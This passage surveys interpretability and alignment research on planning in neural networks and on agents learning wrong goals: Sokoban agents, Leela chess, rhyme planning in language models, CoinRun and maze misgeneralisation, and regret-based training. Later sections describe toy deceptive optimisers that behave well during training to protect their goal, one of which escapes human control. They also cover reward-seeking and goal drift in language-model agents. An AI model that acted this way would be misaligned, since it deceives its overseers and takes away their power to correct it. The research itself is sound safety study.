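In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network based on a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. Its input is a picture of a 10 × 10 board with four boxes, and its output is a move. It has three layers that pass information between neighbouring squares and keep a memory from one move to the next. All three layers run three times before each move. Nothing in the design simulates the game or tries out moves. During training, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box put on a target, and lost 0.1 for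 every step. The network has 1.29 million parameters, and after two billion training steps it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. A network with no memory and more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

An agent with a large collection of reflexes and no plan might also play this well. To look for a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probe got at least 90% of the box moves right 50 steps before they happened.

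They then edited the activations so that the probe would read a different direction. The agent pushed the box the new way in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have got the box stuck, which the network tended not to follow. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. Similar edits to the agent's own path worked much less often (7% and 21%), so the plan that affects its behaviour is mostly a plan for the boxes.

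Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result with their own copy of the design, which they trained for 250 million steps. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

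These levels are simple, and the researchers had to repeat part of the edit at every step. The repetition seems to matter, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually went back to a better plan once they stopped interfering. Still, the two studies together are strong evidence that the agent acts on the moves the probes read out.

### Thinking time and pacing

If the network builds its plan gradually, more time should produce a better plan. Taufeeque and colleagues froze the game at the start of a level and showed the network the same picture for several steps. Its plans became longer and more accurate, and six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Much of the benefit came from avoiding early mistakes. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network put its first box on a target about four steps too soon on those levels. Bush and colleagues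 checked copies of their network saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra time at around the point when its plans became readable.

The trained agent also gains extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these cycles start in the first five moves of a level, when an irreversible mistake does the most harm. The agent's plans are worse than usual at the start of a cycle and improve faster than usual during it.

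The researchers intervened in several ways to test whether this was a coincidence. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, and the agent replaced much of its cycling with standing still. A few cycles are probably accidental, but most seem to give the agent time to plan.

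The network's planning also carries over to larger boards. The last part of the network, which turns activations into a move, accepts only 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that lets the rest of the network run on boards of any size. The probe agreed with the original part on 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. The modified network solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, but it also solved only 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size. The largest boards it solved had three to four times the area of any in training. On a simple zigzag corridor, however, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 and failed on anything larger, however long it waited.

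### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a board-shaped grid with one number per square. They call 59 of these "path channels". A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

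To check this labelling, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

The network builds its plan from both ends. One set of weights uses the picture to place the first few moves next to the boxes and the targets. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen each path. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, so one kernel can extend paths anywhere on the board. Forward kernels extend a path from a box in the direction of travel, and backward kernels extend one from a target in the opposite direction.

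Take a box on square 2 of a straight corridor and a target on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 2 to 6. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the "box right" channel fills up like this:

| Stage | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 | Square 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moves placed | → | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | → | → | |
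| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | |

Corners need a second kind of kernel, which passes a value from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

The network adds negative values at walls and targets, which stop paths there and let it back out of dead ends. If there were a wall on square 4, the negative value would spread back along the path and cancel the arrow on square 3, then the one on square 2. A weaker alternative, such as pushing the box down first, could then grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 level where the network first follows a dead end and then recovers. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 other levels, the same edit prevented the network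 from abandoning a path in 85% of cases when applied to the long-term channels and 49% when applied to the short-term ones, which also use negative values for other purposes.

When two routes are open, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on each square until only the strongest stays active. Deleting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active at once. In the intact network, the remaining box plan passes to channels for the agent's own movements, and from there to a few channels that hold only the next action. Editing those last channels changed the agent's move at least 98.9% of the time.

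This account also explains the zigzag failure. The values fade as a path gets longer, because training never required very long paths, so on large boards the plan disappears after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25, but a larger factor made the plans unstable. Repairing a failure this way is better evidence for the explanation than fitting the network's ordinary behaviour would be. The researchers also found the path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different seeds.

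This explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, and they do not know how it decides when to switch. Shifting the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the agent follows for no apparent reason. These findings also concern a single design whose grid-shaped memory matches the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in the same kind playing a small version of Pac-Man, but nobody has described those mechanisms in comparable detail.

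### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a competitive chess engine that was not built for research on planning. Its task is narrow, but its network has about 109 million parameters and takes far too much compute to train hundreds of times. The engine normally combines this network with a search program that tries out possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network then chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It had learned from games played with the full search, so it was in effect trained to predict the search's results.

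The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a sentence, so researchers can examine what information it stores for a particular square. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the checkmate on the third move (counting both players' moves).

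Three experiments suggest that the network takes the third move into account:

- They patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most important of the unrelated squares gave only 0.55.
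- One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did far more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- A simple probe could name the square where the third move ends with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

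The patching result is the most persuasive because the researchers chose alterations that changed this network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, which makes shallow pattern recognition a less likely explanation. But they selected hard puzzles that the network gets right, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the first move ended, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The researchers also followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

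Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both points. Probes found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though accuracy for the seventh was low. In positions with two roughly equal first moves, patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both moves.

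However, the mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially when checkmate followed. In puzzles where all three moves ended on different squares, no single head mattered much. This looks more like several specialised tricks than one general procedure, and Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

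### When look-ahead loses

Even when the network finds the right move by looking ahead, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Under the selection rules of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move is the top choice at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

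An intermediate layer could produce the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The same squares and attention head mattered, though their effects were somewhat smaller. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The network usually played a safer move instead of the forgotten solution. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. By standard chess criteria, the late layers also gave more weight to safety than the earlier ones. When the researchers steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

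This is good evidence that a habit of safe play contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovers an answer the network already had, because in a general set of puzzles, steering also let the network solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before. With steering, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously got wrong, but failed 129 it had previously got right.

The training objective does not explain these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that generates the network's training targets and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, where it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Cautious play probably works in most positions, and the network also plays cautiously in rare positions where doing so is a mistake. Anyone who finds an algorithm inside a network therefore still has to check how often it determines the output.

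### Search or stored heuristics?

A related dispute concerns Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is the list of moves so far, not the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2023) showed that probes could recover the state of each square from the network, and that editing this internal representation of the board changed which moves the network predicted as legal. So a network can learn to track a state that it was never shown. Jenner and colleagues point out that this differs from look-ahead, because it concerns the present board, which Leela receives as input.

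The network could also lack a single compact procedure for updating its internal board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an analysis published online, traces the internal board to many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. Together, such rules can get almost every square right.

But a network that uses local rules can still plan. Each kernel in the Sokoban network is also a local rule, roughly "if the plan pushes a box right from here, it should push it right from the next square too". The network plans by applying these rules repeatedly, which produces routes for layouts it has never seen. Finding simple parts in a network therefore doesn't settle whether it searches. More useful evidence would be that the network represents several options, that changing the predicted outcome of one changes the choice, and that the procedure still works on larger problems or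 under slightly different rules.

The Sokoban network does well on these tests. It keeps rival routes active for a while, drops a route when a negative value marks it as blocked, and works on larger boards. Bush and colleagues also saw it revise its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, although walls never change in training. Leela does less well so far. There is some evidence that it considers two lines of play, but its mechanisms vary with the type of position, and Cruz leaves testing it on chess with altered rules to future work.

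The remaining disagreement is about whether the network evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that it does not search, partly because they looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The 2025 study instead presents the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. It treats the strength of a path's activations as a learned value. Targets raise this value, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the path with the strongest activations.

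One of their experiments shows how loose this notion of value is. The reward function penalises every step, so a faithful value would be lower for longer routes. The researchers started the network with two partial plans, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network selected the longer one. When the longer plan was instead three squares short, the network selected the shorter one. It normally selects short routes only because they connect first.

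This network can safely be called a planner. Calling it a mesa-optimiser is defensible on a generous reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to represent its own objective internally. The network generates options and selects among them, and its selection rule differs slightly from the reward. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be spread over the weights that start paths at targets and stop them at walls. Nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that could be changed without changing the planner. The closest attempt used a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. Editing the representation that the probe read changed the agent's behaviour only about 5% of the time, although the probe was not very accurate.

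That label is harder to apply to Leela. Its network chooses a move and also estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The part that picks moves evidently doesn't just maximise the network's estimate of winning.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models can write out a plan in words, and current frontier models often do. Whether they also plan silently, within their activations, matters for safety because nobody can monitor such a plan by reading the model's text. Much of the research uses rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it" and answered with a line ending in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, in which a model picks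 "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads up to it, from improvising, in which it writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end. The Haiku study found a representation of "rabbit" before the second line began, and changing it altered both the last word and the words before it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two requirements for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A successful probe doesn't show that either requirement is met, because it could just as easily predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

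The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. The researchers found features (directions in the activations that represent a concept) for the planned word. Removing these features made the model worse at producing "an", while amplifying them in examples that a model had got wrong often corrected the answer. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which a model can produce by default.

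Couplets required planning over a longer distance, and the results were mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line for those of another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so there was some forward planning. But when they removed the last word from each second line, the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. These models write most of the second line without preparing for its ending, and near the end they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

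Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Probes could read the future rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored there. The others still relied on the rhyming word in the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of the rhyme to the line break.

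*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because the definitions do. *What's the plan?* counts a model as planning forward if it forms an early representation that encodes properties of a later word, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require that representation to cause the model to produce the word.

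All of these models are much weaker than today's frontier systems, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with size, so negative results at 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about the largest models. The training method may matter too. If a language model in pretraining fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect the words that follow. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, could not move a box again after pushing it into a corner. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more of this pressure to plan.

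## When does a trained agent pursue the wrong goal?

An agent can plan well and still pursue the wrong goal. This tends to happen when the wrong goal is easier for the network to learn and earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in almost every training level. Researchers can produce this failure at will in small games, and they can often prevent it by adding a few training levels where the two goals conflict. The best evidence from language models concerns the wrong goal of satisfying whatever grades the model's work, which this remedy may not fix.

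### Hubinger's proposal and Shah's reply

Shortly after publishing his list of concrete experiments in 2019, Hubinger described in more detail the one he most wanted someone to run, a definitive demonstration of an agent whose abilities carry over to a new situation while its objective does not. In his example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. Researchers then test it in a larger maze where the arrow is not at the end. An agent that wanders about has failed to generalise, but one that heads efficiently for the arrow has kept its skill and is using it for the wrong goal.

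Hubinger worried that such a demonstration could be trivial. If a researcher deliberately makes two reward functions identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He therefore wanted an environment with many natural proxies, quantities that usually correlate with the reward. He also wanted to learn which proxies networks tend to learn, and guessed that they would be those that are easy to optimise and simple to describe in terms of the input.

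Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had drafted a similar proposal but disagreed about what researchers would learn from it. He thought there were so many possible objectives that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce a wrong one, so knowing which wrong ones it produces would not help much. He cared more about convincing machine-learning researchers, so he preferred a realistic setting such as Minecraft. He also rejected Hubinger's condition that the network must search internally, because heuristics that look nothing like search can work in new situations.

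### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the CoinRun agents described earlier, they tested a version of Hubinger's maze and two other tasks:

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the far right | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually missing the coin |
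| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The keys-and-chests task, which Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, is the least contrived. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy. When keys are plentiful, half of them are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. It sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A commenter on Hubinger's proposal had predicted this kind of failure. If an agent always has to do X before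 it can do the rewarded Y, it may come to value both, and then pursue X alone once X becomes easy.

In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still picked up a moved coin somewhat more often than they would have bumped into an invisible one. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

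The CoinRun agent's exact goal is also hard to identify. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Neither had learned to value the coin, since the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

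An agent may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it can observe its reward falling. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the right order but had instead learned to follow another agent. When the other agent visited the spheres in the wrong order, the trained agent kept following it and losing reward.

### Inside the cheese-seeking network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares of the maze. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner.

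In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it doesn't simply go to the corner. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps along the path. The network seems more likely to go to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if walls make the walk long. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

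In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese.

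That effect is far larger than any achieved by editing the Sokoban network's next target. But the edit mainly changes where the network represents the cheese, rather than how much it values cheese. The edit also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the 11 channels are not the whole mechanism.

Steering was similarly lopsided. Subtracting a "cheese" direction, computed by comparing the same maze with and without cheese, made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right" direction strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the pull.

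### Predicting which goal an agent learns

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) partly answers Hubinger's question about which proxies networks favour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

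The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.7% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal.

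To explain these patterns, they propose a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features, in proportion to how strongly the network responds to each, until the goal is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 1 and the network learns about shape four times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts at 0.2 and needs another 0.8, of which "ring" gets 0.64 and "red" gets 0.16. The red ring is now worth 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but the red cross is worth 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the agent would still prefer its old goal. The agent also learns less about "ring" because "red" already had value. If it had trained on the red ring alone, "ring" would have reached 0.8.

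Brown and Young fitted a version of this model, with 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. This suggests that Shah was too pessimistic about the value of studying which wrong goals networks learn. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and the study used only one network design, one kind of maze and one seed per agent. The preference for shape may not be general either, since Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line.

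### Average reward and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why a few training levels can matter so much. It defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing moves) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than a set amount *C* below the best possible.

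Standard training aims to maximise expected value, the average reward over the training levels. The alternative is minimax expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and training tries to minimise that regret.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%.

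| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average reward in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Real training only gets close to the optimum, so suppose it can end with any policy within 0.02 of the best score. Both the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker meet that threshold on average reward, but only the cheese-seeker meets it on worst-case regret. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of deployment levels, the corner-seeker's average reward falls to 0.10.

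The difference is clearer for intermediate policies. An agent might always succeed when the cheese is in the corner, and go to it with probability *r* when it is elsewhere. Its average reward in training is only 0.01 × (1 − *r*) below the maximum, so any value of *r* is acceptable when training on average reward. Its worst-case regret is 1 − *r*, so when training on regret, the policy is acceptable only if *r* is at least 0.98.

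The two theorems generalise this example. Here ε is the tolerance, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in deployment. If α is no larger than ε, average-reward training can accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than β*C* of the true reward there. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see the level can act optimally in every one. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε on any mix of levels. The tolerance limits the loss in each level separately, whereas the average loss can be small despite a large loss in a rare level.

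An adversary that minimised reward would be less useful than one that maximises regret. It could pick mazes with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so picking them would not help an adversary maximise it.

The first theorem shows only that average-reward training can accept a misguided policy. Whether training finds such a policy depends on which goal the network learns more easily. The second theorem applies only to levels the adversary can generate, and assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. If none of these levels separates the two goals, training on them cannot help. A related general lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training an agent where two goals are indistinguishable may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

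### Regret training in gridworlds

In practice, no adversary can search every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that store levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them. One method, a form of prioritised level replay, can only reuse levels that have already come up by chance. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. The researchers compared both with standard training in three gridworlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from zero to 10%. They also did a run on distinguishing levels alone.

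When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents given standard training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The same was true in a version of keys and chests. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. These results, along with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, suggest that there is no universal safe share. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels, where standard training failed.

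The regret methods failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that they hardly ever entered the store. ACCEL could succeed even when the training distribution contained no such levels, but only if its random edits could create them.

Estimating regret was harder because the best possible reward in a level is normally unknown. The practical estimate instead uses the highest reward the agent has achieved there. In keys and chests, an agent that hoards keys may never have done well in a level with few chests. Its best score is then too low, so its regret looks small and the adversary selects other levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training on that task. When regret was calculated from the true maximum reward for each maze, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. That calculation is possible only because the mazes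 are simple enough to solve exactly.

### Deceptive optimisers built by hand

Regret training also doesn't protect against an agent that can tell training from deployment if the adversary can't produce a level that looks like deployment. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a dangerous version of this called deceptive alignment, in which an agent with a wrong goal behaves well during training so that training doesn't change its goal. Two people have since built toy versions and posted them online.

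The simpler one has no neural network. The agent outputs a number *y*, and the base objective is to minimise *y*². The agent's own objective is instead to keep *y* close to a target θ in every episode, including those after training ends. The target starts at 0.8. In each episode, the agent chooses *c* and outputs *y* = *c* × θ. During training, gradient descent then adjusts θ to reduce *y*².

With a learning rate of 1, an agent that chooses *c* = 0.5 outputs 0.4, and the update cuts θ from 0.8 to 0.4. An agent that chooses *c* = 0.03 outputs 0.024, and θ falls only to about 0.799. Only the first 20 of the 100 episodes were training. The programmer worked backwards from the last episode to find the best choice at each one. The agent started at *c* = 0.03. After training, updates could no longer reduce θ, so the agent's best choice was to output θ.

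When all 100 episodes were training episodes, the agent still began cautiously, at *c* = 0.05. The programmer had expected it to take as much as it could before its target changed. By the end, θ had fallen to 0.08, so prolonged training had largely corrected the goal.

The other toy environment is a gridworld. The agent should move upwards while staying near a diagonal line, and it escapes human control once it reaches height 6. It plans up to 12 steps ahead using a learned estimate of the loss function. Training covers only heights up to 5, so the estimate can be badly wrong above that. In the first published run, the agent followed the line until it had escaped human control, then moved away from the line.

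The programmer later found a bug that let the agent lower its imagined losses by changing its own estimate of the loss. After the fix, 20 runs produced two deceptive agents, both milder than the original. Eleven other agents were mostly or fully aligned, and the remaining seven either strayed openly or never got very high.

In both toy examples, the programmer built in the planning and the knowledge of when training or control would end and how training changes the agent. In the first, the programmer also built in the wrong goal and the agent's concern for future episodes. These examples show that deception can be the best strategy for an agent with all of these properties, but they are not evidence that training a network would produce such an agent. One property did arise in the gridworld without being programmed, because the estimate of the loss was wrong where there was no data, which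 is ordinary out-of-distribution error.

### A wrong goal without an internal optimiser

None of the trained agents in these games is known to be a mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. One of them later called this a matter of definition, and thought it reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimiser even if it does no explicit search.

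The same objection came up when Barnett proposed keys and chests. A commenter pointed out that an agent might collect too many keys with a very simple policy, which would show a wrong goal but not an internal optimiser. The proposed answer was to write two agents by hand, one to collect keys and one to open chests, each as efficiently as possible, and see which the trained agent resembles. This would be a good test of which goal fits the agent's behaviour, but a purely behavioural test can't detect an internal search.

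Langosco and colleagues offered a way to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square on the grid with how likely it would be under an arbitrary rule for moving. In a small gridworld, an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

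Another participant in the discussion of keys and chests asked why internal search matters, since the danger comes from capable behaviour aimed at the wrong goal. That is right for the CoinRun failure but not for deception, since both toy deceivers had to look ahead to see that behaving well now would protect their goals.

### Wrong goals in language-model agents

Early evidence from language models came from prompting. DeepMind gave its model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, where the model first had to ask for the values of the unknowns. Every example had two unknowns, so the examples were equally consistent with asking only for the values needed and with always asking at least one question. DeepMind then tested the model on expressions with other numbers of unknowns, including none.

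*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a task closer to keys and chests. In a text gridworld where a key opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model collected it 67.3% of the time. However, the model was not trained on this task, and its prompt explained what keys and doors were for. The results show that a goal-like object can distract a language model, but they provide little evidence about what goals it learns in training.

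Agents can also drift from their goal during a long task. In a *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, language models traded stocks under instructions to pursue either profit or lower emissions. All of them drifted from the assigned goal under pressure, especially after long periods of pursuing the other goal as a means to an end. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that when researchers switched the instructions partway through a run, model families differed greatly in how far they kept pursuing the old goal. Since the models' parameters don't change, the cause is the text in their context, and this related failure needs a different remedy.

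*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can cause such a failure in a language model. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. At first the model chose each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63, but cut accuracy on B questions from 0.40 to zero. The reward didn't refer to either name, but only Alice earned any on A questions, so training favoured Alice, including her refusal to answer B questions. Training that improves a model on a task in one setting can therefore make it worse at the same task in another. Because the researchers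 built both characters into the model, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary training produces a wrong goal. It studies checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. It tests whether the model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its output) will reward. The two usually coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

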